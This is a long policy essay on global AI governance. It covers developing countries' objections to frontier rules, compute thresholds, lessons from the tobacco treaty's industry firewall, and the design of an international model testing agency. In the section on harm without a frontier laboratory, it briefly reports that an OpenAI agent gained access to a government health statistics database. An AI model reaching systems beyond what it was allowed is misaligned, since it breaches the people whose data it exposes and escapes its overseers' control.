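Governments object to AI rules for different reasons. Some want to take part in drafting them, some want access to chips and models, and some fear duties that only companies in rich countries can meet. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, think developing countries are unlikely to unite, partly because their capabilities differ so much.

The complaint that latecomers are underrepresented in international AI rule-making is the easiest to document. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began, Kenya was its only African member, and neither India nor Brazil belonged to it. *Governing AI*, an opinion article in Pakistan's The News, cites a Stanford report that a few advanced economies have produced 75% of the world's AI legislation. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for an African voice in global AI governance. In 2025,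 the BRICS group of large emerging economies, chaired by Brazil, said the United Nations should be at the centre of that governance.

Every UN member can already join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York in May 2027. But the dialogue can't make binding rules, and a small country may have no delegate who can judge a technical draft.

Complaints about access are older than the current debate on safety. In a 2023 declaration from Havana, the Group of 77 (G77), the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies that hold back its members' development. India put access first when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in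 secret, and called for open, shared code.

Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026). They recognised that every country needs affordable access to AI resources, but the main initiatives they listed are voluntary. On security, they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside "appropriate policy frameworks". The declaration therefore put no new duty on the leading developers, even though the summit was meant to give latecomers a voice.

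Four months later, when the US government made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable, India learned how easily it could lose access. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19% in the United States. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026) reports that India asked Washington for protection against further "abrupt" cut-offs. The grievance is serious, but it was caused by American export controls, not a global safety rule. A treaty could even help India by limiting when one government may cut off another country's users.

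China raises all three complaints. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 favours open-source development and help for poorer countries with computing and training. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could end up exclusive to a few countries and companies. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that the organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

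Chinese officials and advisers have been much less receptive to limits on development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the American developers' proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount".

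### Twenty countries without the two leaders

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, the day OpenAI asked the United States to lead on technical standards, Finland and Norway launched an appeal that the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

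1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

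The first request is stricter than OpenAI's proposal, which ruled out compulsory review before release. The first signatories were twenty countries, including five G77 members: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. India, Brazil and Nigeria weren't among them. Three days later South Africa's foreign minister told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules", so a government can want both a role in making the rules and strict rules.

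The signatories said that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But they promised other countries only expertise and evaluation, which would not have helped Indian users when Fable disappeared.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects other governments' positions from that week. Pakistan took calls for a slowdown seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. His position would apply equally to American companies operating in Argentina, so it isn't really a latecomer's objection.

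Neither the United States nor China signed. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so the signatories' main way to regulate them is to set conditions for selling in the signatories' markets.

### Whom a threshold would reach

A duty that starts at a computing threshold affects a latecomer country only if one of its developers can train a model with that much computing. India is a useful test. In PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Modi said that the government's AI programme had 38,000 chips available, with 24,000 more to come within six months. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40% of its capacity for useful work.

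| Chips training one model | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations (US state laws) |
|---|---|---|
| All 38,000 | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| 4,000 | 10 weeks | 2 years |

In practice India shares these chips among many start-ups, and some of the chips are slower than this. But a start-up with a tenth of the pool could cross the EU threshold in a few months, so an Indian company could plausibly face the EU's duties soon. The American state laws are much less of a concern because their heaviest duties also depend on revenue.

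Even some successful challengers have stayed below these limits. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its January 2025 open-weight model, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Leading Chinese developers have since trained larger models, and some have probably crossed the threshold.

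No developer in Nigeria, Pakistan or Bangladesh has announced a model near that size. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that their governments have little money for AI industrial policy but can still help businesses adopt the technology. Of the countries that object, China has by far the most to lose from frontier thresholds.

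### Open weights matter to more countries

Limits on open-weight models would affect far more people in these countries, because they would reach users as well as developers. CSIS's *An Open Door* considers how open models could lower the barrier to entry for developing countries. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded a model can adapt it to Swahili and keep patients' data in the building, and no foreign government can switch the model off. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* argues that an approach built on containing AI would cement the position of large companies in rich countries. A ban on open weights seems much more likely to do that than a duty to test the largest models.

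A ban wouldn't remove models that people had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind each year. If only Western governments imposed it, users in Africa and South Asia would probably turn to Chinese models. China has an interest in that outcome. Mithun MK notes in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026) that President Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI at the BRICS summit in September 2026.

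### Arguing for the home team

Some governments that speak for latecomers are also promoting their own companies. Modi told the New Delhi summit that three Indian companies had launched AI models there, and invited the audience to "design and develop in India". Chang would see no problem with this, since he wanted developing countries to help their young industries. But a national champion can also capture its own government, and what suits an Indian model developer may not suit an Indian farmer who needs a cheap and reliable model.

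India's interests also conflict. Its technology minister wants the country to become the world's "AI application capital", Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026) reports, and that goal depends on access to other countries' models. The government hasn't settled its approach to AI policy either. The minister promised a consultation paper by early November, but the ministry still hadn't published it on 6 December, citing advances in AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

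China's domestic AI rules weaken its case against international obligations. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. This burden differs from a foreign safety test because Chinese officials run the process and its main purpose is to control what the models write. Still, Chinese developers nearly caught up with the American leaders despite this requirement and a shortage of chips, so approval before release evidently doesn't stop a well-funded latecomer from advancing.

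A complaint that global rules hold latecomers back can be right or wrong whatever the government's motives for making it. The UAE signed the September appeal even though it funds its own Falcon models. It is better to test such a complaint by asking whether the government wants relief for every small developer or only for its own, and whether it would accept the same duties once its companies caught up.

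### Harm without a frontier laboratory

AI can harm countries that have no AI industry. During the UN meetings, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database. Australia can afford security specialists, but a poorer government might not notice a similar intrusion. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, poor countries would probably wait longest for vaccines, as they did with Covid-19.

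*AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* goes further and argues that small groups will first use AI to seize lasting power in countries that use frontier models but don't produce them, where safeguards are weaker. This forecast is plausible, though frontier developers could cut off the plotters' access if they noticed them in time.

These dangers give latecomers a reason to want frontier rules. They also make the complaint about seats more pressing, because people who would bear the harm should have some say over which risks to accept. Nigeria answers that delay also harms people, such as patients whom a better medical model would have saved. But a limit on the most dangerous new models would leave existing ones available, and many clinics could still benefit greatly from those.

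### What other treaties gave latecomers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most encouraging precedent. Developing countries could delay its main controls by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kg of those chemicals per person. The delay therefore depended partly on how much damage a country was doing, and a poor country with a large and growing industry could lose it. Rich countries set up a fund to help factories in developing countries switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined.

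The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases only for a list of richer countries. China had no limit, although it became the largest emitter within a decade, and the United States refused to ratify partly because of such exemptions. An AI treaty that exempted developers by nationality would have the same defect and would also give companies a reason to move their most dangerous training to exempt countries. Varying the duties makes more sense for governments than for models. A poor country could pay less and use another country's evaluators, while a model that can help make a biological weapon would face the same test wherever its developer was based. Treating China differently from poorer countries may also be easier than at Kyoto, since in 2025 China said it would stop seeking special treatment in new WTO negotiations.

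TRIPS gave developing countries extra time to change their patent laws. Extra time suits slow work such as setting up a regulator, but it is a poor fit for model testing, because a dangerous model released during a ten-year grace period could spread worldwide.

Technical aid can remove the cost of complying with a rule while leaving the duty in place. If a public institute tested a small developer's model free of charge, the developer would save the fee without users losing the protection. Existing aid mostly supports the use of AI. Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) describes a UN agency's programme in ten pilot countries, including India, which covers skills and computing as well as a place to check systems for safety before wider use.

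Guaranteed access, which India asked Washington for, has the most mixed record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up weapons, but it let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs. India has never signed the treaty and calls it discriminatory. India would probably respond the same way to an AI treaty that let today's leaders keep capabilities while denying them to everyone else.

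A 2011 agreement on pandemic influenza is an example of a fairer exchange. Countries share virus samples through the World Health Organization, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts promising something in return, such as a tenth of their pandemic vaccine production. Latecomers in AI also have things that developers want. At the UN, the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to its cobalt, and India has a market that no large developer can easily ignore. But a company can't guarantee access if its government can overrule it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. For a similar exchange to work in AI, the United States would have to limit its use of export controls, and it has shown no sign of accepting that.

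## Keeping an industry out of the room: Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the tobacco industry. Most treaties leave governments free to take advice from any company. Article 5.3 is probably the best-known rule in international law for keeping an industry away from officials, and some researchers want similar rules for AI.

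### What the companies' own files revealed

In 1998 cigarette makers settled a lawsuit with the state of Minnesota and agreed to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. WHO then asked a committee of experts to search the files for attempts to undermine its work. The committee reported in 2000 that companies had staged events to draw attention away from tobacco's harms, tried to cut WHO's budget and set other UN agencies against it. The companies had also tried to persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-world agenda, often through groups that hid their funding. The tobacco files are a reason to ask who funds the groups that encourage governments to object to AI rules on behalf of latecomers, even though those governments may be sincere.

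WHO's governing assembly cited the committee's findings in a resolution and concluded that the industry had long acted "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments". This is the kind of proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* quote the resolution in their first paragraph.

### How an official would apply the guidelines

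Article 5.3 is one sentence long, and governments have to follow it only "in accordance with national law". The 2008 guidelines add 34 recommendations, which governments are free to adopt in part.

Suppose a cigarette company asks a health ministry for a meeting about a planned packaging rule. The official in charge should agree only if the meeting is strictly necessary for regulating the company or its products. If she just wants sales figures, she can demand them in writing. If she must meet, she should do so in public where possible, give notice beforehand and publish a record. She should also correct any impression that the ministry and the company are partners.

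If a tobacco company offers to help with a rule, the official working on it should refuse the company's draft, any voluntary code meant to replace the rule, and any company campaign against youth smoking. She should also turn down gifts, free services and donations. Her ministry shouldn't give related work to a consultant with a conflict of interest or put a company employee on an advisory committee.

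The official must declare and sell any tobacco shares. If she plans to join the industry within a set period after leaving her post, she must tell the ministry, but the guidelines don't forbid her from taking the job.

Governments should make tobacco companies report regularly on their production, revenue, marketing, lobbying, charitable giving and political donations, and penalise them for giving false information. Governments should also register the industry's lobbyists and affiliated groups, and deny the industry tax breaks and other incentives.

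State-owned cigarette makers get no special treatment. Officials who manage them shouldn't set tobacco policy, and company representatives shouldn't join their country's delegation to treaty meetings.

### How far governments have carried it out

*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked the laws and reports of 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations. Countries had implemented only 16% of these, and only eight had implemented more than half. Most of the measures counted were general ethics rules that countries had introduced for other reasons. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many countries' reports were incomplete and few officials answered the researchers' emails.

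Countries that restricted contact with the tobacco industry usually did so only for health officials, so companies could still lobby finance and trade ministries. Only four countries explicitly told officials to refuse draft laws from third parties acting for the industry. Published records of meetings mostly gave the date, the names and the broad topic. Rules that covered only meetings left out letters and phone calls.

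More recent evidence from India is similar. For *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 states that had adopted such policies. Fewer than half of the states had an active oversight committee, and in nine states hardly anyone outside the health department knew the policy existed. Participants still thought the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse industry money. But many of them were judging a policy they worked on, and some of the interference may have become harder to see.

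Campaign groups regularly publish the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which scores countries out of 100, with higher scores meaning more interference. Groups in each country use public information to answer 20 questions under seven headings, covering matters such as the industry's part in policy-making, unnecessary contact and conflicts of interest (Global Tobacco Index, 2025).

*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) scores 100 countries, from 14 for Brunei to 98 for the Dominican Republic, where higher scores mean more interference. Of the 90 countries with earlier scores, 46 did worse than before and 34 did better. China, whose government owns the country's dominant cigarette maker, got the worst possible score for industry involvement in policy-making. The three worst countries overall were the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States,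 none of which has ratified the treaty. The treaty may have helped the countries that joined, but governments friendly to the industry are also less likely to join.

Because the index relies on public information, a country that publishes its meetings can look worse than one that hides them. Brunei, an absolute monarchy with little independent press, may deserve its first place, but outsiders would struggle to check this.

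The index also mixes industry interference with policies that tobacco campaigners oppose. New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes this largely to the repeal of a law against selling tobacco to future generations, a tax cut that benefited Philip Morris, and people moving between politics and lobbying. But a government could repeal a law because its voters disliked it, without any interference from the industry.

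Some of the cases behind the scores are more persuasive than the scores. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packaging by three years. The anti-corruption commission released documents showing that members had copied lobbyists' written arguments into the bill's explanatory notes. Uganda has put Article 5.3 into its own law, yet in April 2025 a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco's local company to comment on tobacco taxes.

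Fuller rules may still help. Kenya wrote nearly all the recommended measures into regulations in 2014, according to *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*, and came 19th in the 2025 index.

### Who gets into treaty meetings

The treaty's members refuse observer status to organisations that have taken tobacco money or have ties to the industry. Eight non-governmental organisations applied in 2025, and the officers who screen applications recommended rejecting seven (WHO FCTC, *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties*, 2025). Applicants can also be rejected for working in only one country, so a rejection doesn't imply tobacco money.

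Governments' own delegates are much harder to screen. In 2016 the members couldn't agree whether to bar delegates with industry ties or make them sign declarations. A draft decision in WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018) made declarations compulsory for non-governmental organisations but voluntary for states.

The version that governments adopted is much less demanding for states. According to the wording quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, each government states, in any format, that it has observed Article 5.3 and been "mindful" of the advice against sending industry representatives. Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021) counts this among measures that together form "a powerful safeguard". That seems generous, because each government reports on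 its own compliance.

Companies have found several ways around these rules. Before the November 2025 meeting in Geneva, Honduras's foreign ministry invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International to a meeting to coordinate the country's position, according to a government web page quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Brazilian industry groups and members of parliament couldn't enter the sessions, so they met Brazil's ambassador in Geneva several times. A growers' association set up by cigarette companies also came to Geneva, and an American lobby group held a rival conference in a hotel.

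Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies said the composition of the delegations was "a bit out of control" (Sassmannshausen, 2025, *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*). Governments postponed a decision on e-cigarettes and other new products until 2027. They might have done so even without lobbying, since they disagree about whether these products help smokers.

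Some of those excluded have a reasonable complaint. An Indian farmers' federation objected that growers were victims of decisions "taken without their voice". A coalition of e-cigarette advocates in Asia, which denies having industry funding, complained that officials use Article 5.3 to exclude independent consumers. Their case is strongest on e-cigarettes, which are probably much less harmful than smoking and help some people quit, so a company's interests and the public's may partly coincide.

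### Are AI developers like tobacco companies?

The tobacco guidelines rest on "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. That fits a business that loses customers whenever people quit smoking. AI developers also have interests that conflict with the public's, especially over how much to spend on safety and how soon to release a model. But people use AI for medicine, research and ordinary work, and a developer can make money from a model that is safe and useful. Several of the leading developers are also asking for binding rules.

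People who compare the two industries mostly compare their tactics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) likens large technology companies' influence on universities to that of tobacco companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same comparison and gives the example of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, five of whose seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties are a good argument for disclosure, but they don't show that the article was wrong.

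A similar question has come up in negotiations on a plastics treaty. Eco-Business' *Building integrity into the plastics treaty* suggests that some companies could have a legitimate role in research and product redesign if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. This is closer to the position of AI developers.

Even tobacco regulators need information from companies, but governments can demand that information while refusing the companies' advice. Under guidelines that governments adopted in 2010, companies should hand over their own test results, and governments should reject claims that a cigarette's contents are too confidential for officials to see. The laboratories that check compliance must be independent of the industry.

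This part of the tobacco rules may be the most useful for AI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies are particularly hard to regulate because they restrict access to the data that policymakers need. But AI regulators would have to be more careful about publication, since detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker.

### Which clauses would work for AI

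| Tobacco rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| Publish records of meetings | Keep, and include calls and messages |
| Disclose lobbying, donations and funded groups | Keep |
| Refuse gifts and sell shares in the industry | Keep |
| Declare job moves between government and industry | Keep |
| Keep company employees off national delegations | Keep |
| Treat state-owned firms like private ones | Keep |
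| Meet companies only when strictly necessary | Change: meet for a stated technical purpose, with an agenda that officials set |
| Keep company employees off official committees | Change: let them give evidence in public, without a vote |
| Refuse draft rules from companies | Change: publish them as comments, and have officials write the text |
| Give the industry no incentives | Change: separate the officials who fund or buy AI from those who regulate it |
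| Refuse all voluntary agreements | Drop until the law guarantees access to models |
| Avoid research from institutions with industry funding | Drop: require disclosure and independent checks instead |

An AI regulator could adopt the first six rules and lose almost no information. The rule on job moves suits AI because it requires only a declaration. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer, so a ban on hiring them would leave a public institute short of staff. The rule on state-owned firms would cover state-backed models such as the UAE's Falcon.

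The next four rules need changes because officials will have to talk to developers often. An engineer may need to explain why a test failed or how a model changed during training, but doesn't need a vote on what the company must do in response.

The last two rules would deny an AI regulator some of the information it needs. A tobacco inspector can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them, but a regulator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US government's testing institute examine new models before release. An official who followed the tobacco guidelines literally would have had to refuse the offer. The guidelines separately recommend rejecting any voluntary code that a company offers as a substitute for law, and governments could follow that recommendation while still accepting such access.

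The rule on research comes from a 2018 decision that encourages governments to consider keeping work by tobacco-funded research institutions out of policy-making. Developers carry out or pay for much of the research on how to test AI models, so an equivalent rule for AI would exclude some of the best evidence. A regulator could instead ask who paid for a study and have someone else repeat the important tests.

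An AI firewall would also have to avoid the gaps in the tobacco rules. Commerce, finance and defence ministries all influence AI policy, as do heads of government. A rule that covered only a regulator's meetings would not have applied to Mark Zuckerberg's reported phone call to President Trump.

Third parties are a bigger problem, because a badly designed firewall could help the leading developers. If officials stopped meeting AI companies, Google could still reach them through trade associations and think tanks it helps fund, while a small challenger might have nobody to send except its chief executive. Rules on contact would therefore have to cover groups that speak for a company, and officials who meet one developer should offer the others a meeting on the same terms.

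### Who wants a firewall for AI

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the AIAL news study points to remedies sought by campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. These campaigns have called for separating public and private interests, including through binding rules on contact between governments and companies. The summary doesn't specify which meetings such rules would forbid, so it is unclear whether the researchers want anything as strict as the tobacco guidelines.

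The main objection is that governments can't regulate AI well without the developers' knowledge. Kevin Frazier questions whether existing government systems can detect the risks, which supports this objection, as does the practical case for the EU code's separate developer workshops. The need for that knowledge is a good reason for officials to keep meeting developers, but it doesn't justify withholding the minutes, as the EU's AI Office reportedly did.

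## Choosing safeguards for an international AI body

An international AI body can be captured even when its officials keep a proper distance from AI companies, if its founding rules give the companies control of most of its votes or funding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the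 history of finance that a self-regulatory body can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

Suppose several governments and three leading developers set up an International Model Testing Agency. Developers hold six of its ten board seats, and the three leading developers voluntarily contribute 80% of its $100 million yearly budget. Developers also run the tests, and the agency only checks their paperwork. Someone redesigning this agency would have to decide, in this order, who drafts the rules, who pays, who tests, whom the rules cover, who can appeal and when the rules come up for review.

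### Who drafts the rules

With six of the ten votes, the developers can pass or block any rule by themselves. The designer could instead give the drafting to independent experts, as the EU did for its code, or to a panel that no group controls. Such a panel might have three seats for developers (one leader, one smaller rival and one open-weight developer), three for governments, two for independent scientists and two for public-interest groups. If a rule needs six votes, the developers cannot pass or block one alone, which makes it harder for them to weaken the rules. The smaller rival's seat helps prevent rules that exclude competitors, because its holder has a strong incentive to notice a clause that only a leader could meet.

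This works only if the other seven members stay independent. If two of them took consulting work from developers, the industry could count on five votes, enough to block any rule. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a similar worry, which it calls "composition drift", about FINRA's public governors. These seven members should therefore publish their outside income every year and leave the board if any of it comes from a developer.

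Austin complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about AI without political accountability. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for this kind of problem in *Tripartism* (1991). They argued that regular contact helps a regulator and a company learn to cooperate but also makes capture easier. Rotating officials or limiting their discretion reduces both cooperation and capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring in a public-interest group as a third party, with access to the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the same power as the regulator to take a rule-breaker to court.

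*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that this proposal underrates the subtle influence of interest groups. American drug regulation supports the objection. Every five years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates privately with drug companies over how it will use the fees they pay, and the law requires it to hold parallel meetings with the public. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, studied the minutes of 22 of these public meetings. In the latest round, 45 of 54 attendees had ties to the drug industry. The public also learned little about the private talks during the negotiations, so the public meetings served mainly as listening sessions.

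A public advocate needs independent funding and a place in the negotiations where decisions are actually made. Texas has an office that has represented insurance policyholders before the state's regulator since 1991. A Tobin Project book, edited by Carpenter and Moss, lists consumer programmes tied to regulators among the existing defences against capture. At the testing agency, $2 million a year would pay for an advocate's staff of about eight lawyers and engineers, who could read everything the board reads, force a recorded vote on an amendment and appeal against decisions.

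The designer should also require the board to publish each draft and explain every change. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for most of the world, comes close. It makes technical decisions in public meetings, consults on every proposal and publishes its reasoning, including dissents.

These changes make the agency somewhat slower and less expert. The old board could adopt a test at a single meeting, while the new one might need 60 days for comments and 30 more to answer them. The new board could act at once on an urgent danger, but any rule it adopted that way should lapse after six months unless a consultation confirms it. The accounting board's actions in October 2008 show why emergency rules need this limit. Under pressure from the European Union, it skipped consultation and let banks reclassify assets in a way that kept some losses out of their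 profits.

The agency also loses three votes cast by people who know how the models work. The developers' engineers can still advise the panel, and it should consult them. Reiss (2012) points out that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that whether a close relationship between the two serves the public is an empirical question.

### Who pays

An international body can get its money from voluntary contributions, government payments or a compulsory levy on the industry. The IFRS Foundation, the parent of the accounting board, relies on voluntary contributions and on sales of its publications and licences. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use its accounting standards, but just over a quarter of them help to pay for the board, according to the IFRS Foundation (2025).

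This has kept the board fairly independent but short of money. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, governments and other jurisdictional funders supplied 48% of the board's £28.3 million income, while companies and other contributors gave 9%. The foundation ranks funding as its greatest risk. It cut its headcount from 369 to 321 in a year and is shrinking each of its two boards from 14 members to 10. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025) reports that the foundation's managing director said in November 2025 that stable, long-term arrangements needed to replace voluntary donations.

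A compulsory levy can give a regulator a steady income from the companies it regulates. Fees from drug companies paid for 77% of the FDA's $1.76 billion drug review programme in the 2025 financial year, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress*. That is close to the invented agency's 80%, but a drug company can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision. The FDA pools the fees and aims to collect 80% of them as yearly charges on approved products, so its income depends little on how many companies apply. In 2024 it collected 25% less in application fees than it had estimated, but total fees were within 0.2% of the estimated total.

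The FDA's experience also reveals three weaknesses that a designer can avoid:

- **Fee negotiations.** *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that the five-yearly talks have increased the industry's influence and helped to lower standards of evidence. A levy set by a fixed formula gives companies less to bargain over.
- **A growing industry share.** Industry paid 27% of the FDA's drug review budget in 1993 and 75% in 2017, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The law requires a minimum amount of public spending, but at 2025 levels the FDA could meet it with companies paying 84%. A minimum public share would be a better safeguard.
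- **The burden on small firms.** An application with clinical data cost $4.3 million in 2025, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted lower fees for this reason.

Governments could pay the testing agency $40 million a year, and a levy on developers could raise another $60 million. Suppose the levy is 0.04% of a developer's AI revenue above $500 million. If each of the three leaders has $40.5 billion in revenue, each pays $16 million. The other developers, with a combined $30 billion above the threshold, pay $12 million in total. A challenger with revenue of $600 million pays $40,000, and no company's costs jump when it crosses the threshold.

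The three leaders still supply 48% of the budget. The main gain is that they can't stop paying. Under the old arrangement, a single firm could remove about $27 million by leaving. The public money can pay for writing the standards and the levy can pay for running the tests, broadly as the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends.

A levy takes much longer to arrange than a donation because an international body can't tax companies. Each member government would have to pass a law to collect the money, which could take years. Governments can also owe fixed shares of the budget, as members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do, though they sometimes pay late. Until the levy starts, the agency could sign multi-year contracts in which developers promise money and model access together, so they can't quietly withdraw either.

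### Who tests

A developer can test its own models, hire an approved evaluator or hand them to a public laboratory for testing. Self-testing is cheapest, but interest groups can exploit regulators' dependence on industry for data, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016).

Aviation shows both the danger of letting companies help certify their own products and why governments accept it. America's Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator. But the agency's acting head told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all such work itself.

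A public laboratory that repeats some of the tests is a compromise. Suppose a developer submits twenty results, two of which are wrong. If the agency repeats five tests chosen at random, it has a 45% chance of including at least one of the wrong results. If it repeats ten, the chance is 76%. It could improve these odds by also choosing results just below a danger threshold. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the laboratory wouldn't need a cluster as large as a leading developer's, though it would need very good security.

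The agency should also set minimum standards for the developers' tests, including how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability. A developer could add tests but not replace the required ones with easier ones. If the developer's result differs from the agency's, the more worrying one should count until someone explains the difference. This rule resembles the output floor for banks, except that the developer should have no part in calculating the agency's result.

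*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection transfers poorly to AI. IAEA inspectors can verify physical facts, but nobody can yet verify an AI model's capabilities as reliably. Early certificates should therefore include their level of uncertainty. Developers also shouldn't be able to choose who tests them. Governments can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right against several of the most experienced ones.

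Testers may go easy on a company they hope to join. In one study of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs, 15 later worked or consulted for industry. Banning all such moves or all hiring from developers would make recruitment very hard. Kahn reports that the Trump administration nevertheless replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Waiting periods are more practical. New staff could be barred from working on their former employer's models for a year, and departing staff could wait a year, on full pay, before joining a developer whose models they had tested. If ten people a year left on salaries of $250,000, paying them during the wait would cost $2.5 million a year.

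Private evaluators can add capacity if new ones can enter. The agency could let applicants practise on older models, set them a practical examination instead of requiring experience, and decide on applications within 90 days. More people would then hold dangerous information, so the newest evaluators might start with less sensitive tests.

### Whom the rules cover

Developers left out of an AI body's first assessments are spared for now, but they might later have to follow rules that their competitors wrote. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) relays The Information's report that Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments under the project planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The standards could still apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this will create a barrier to entry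 and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards.

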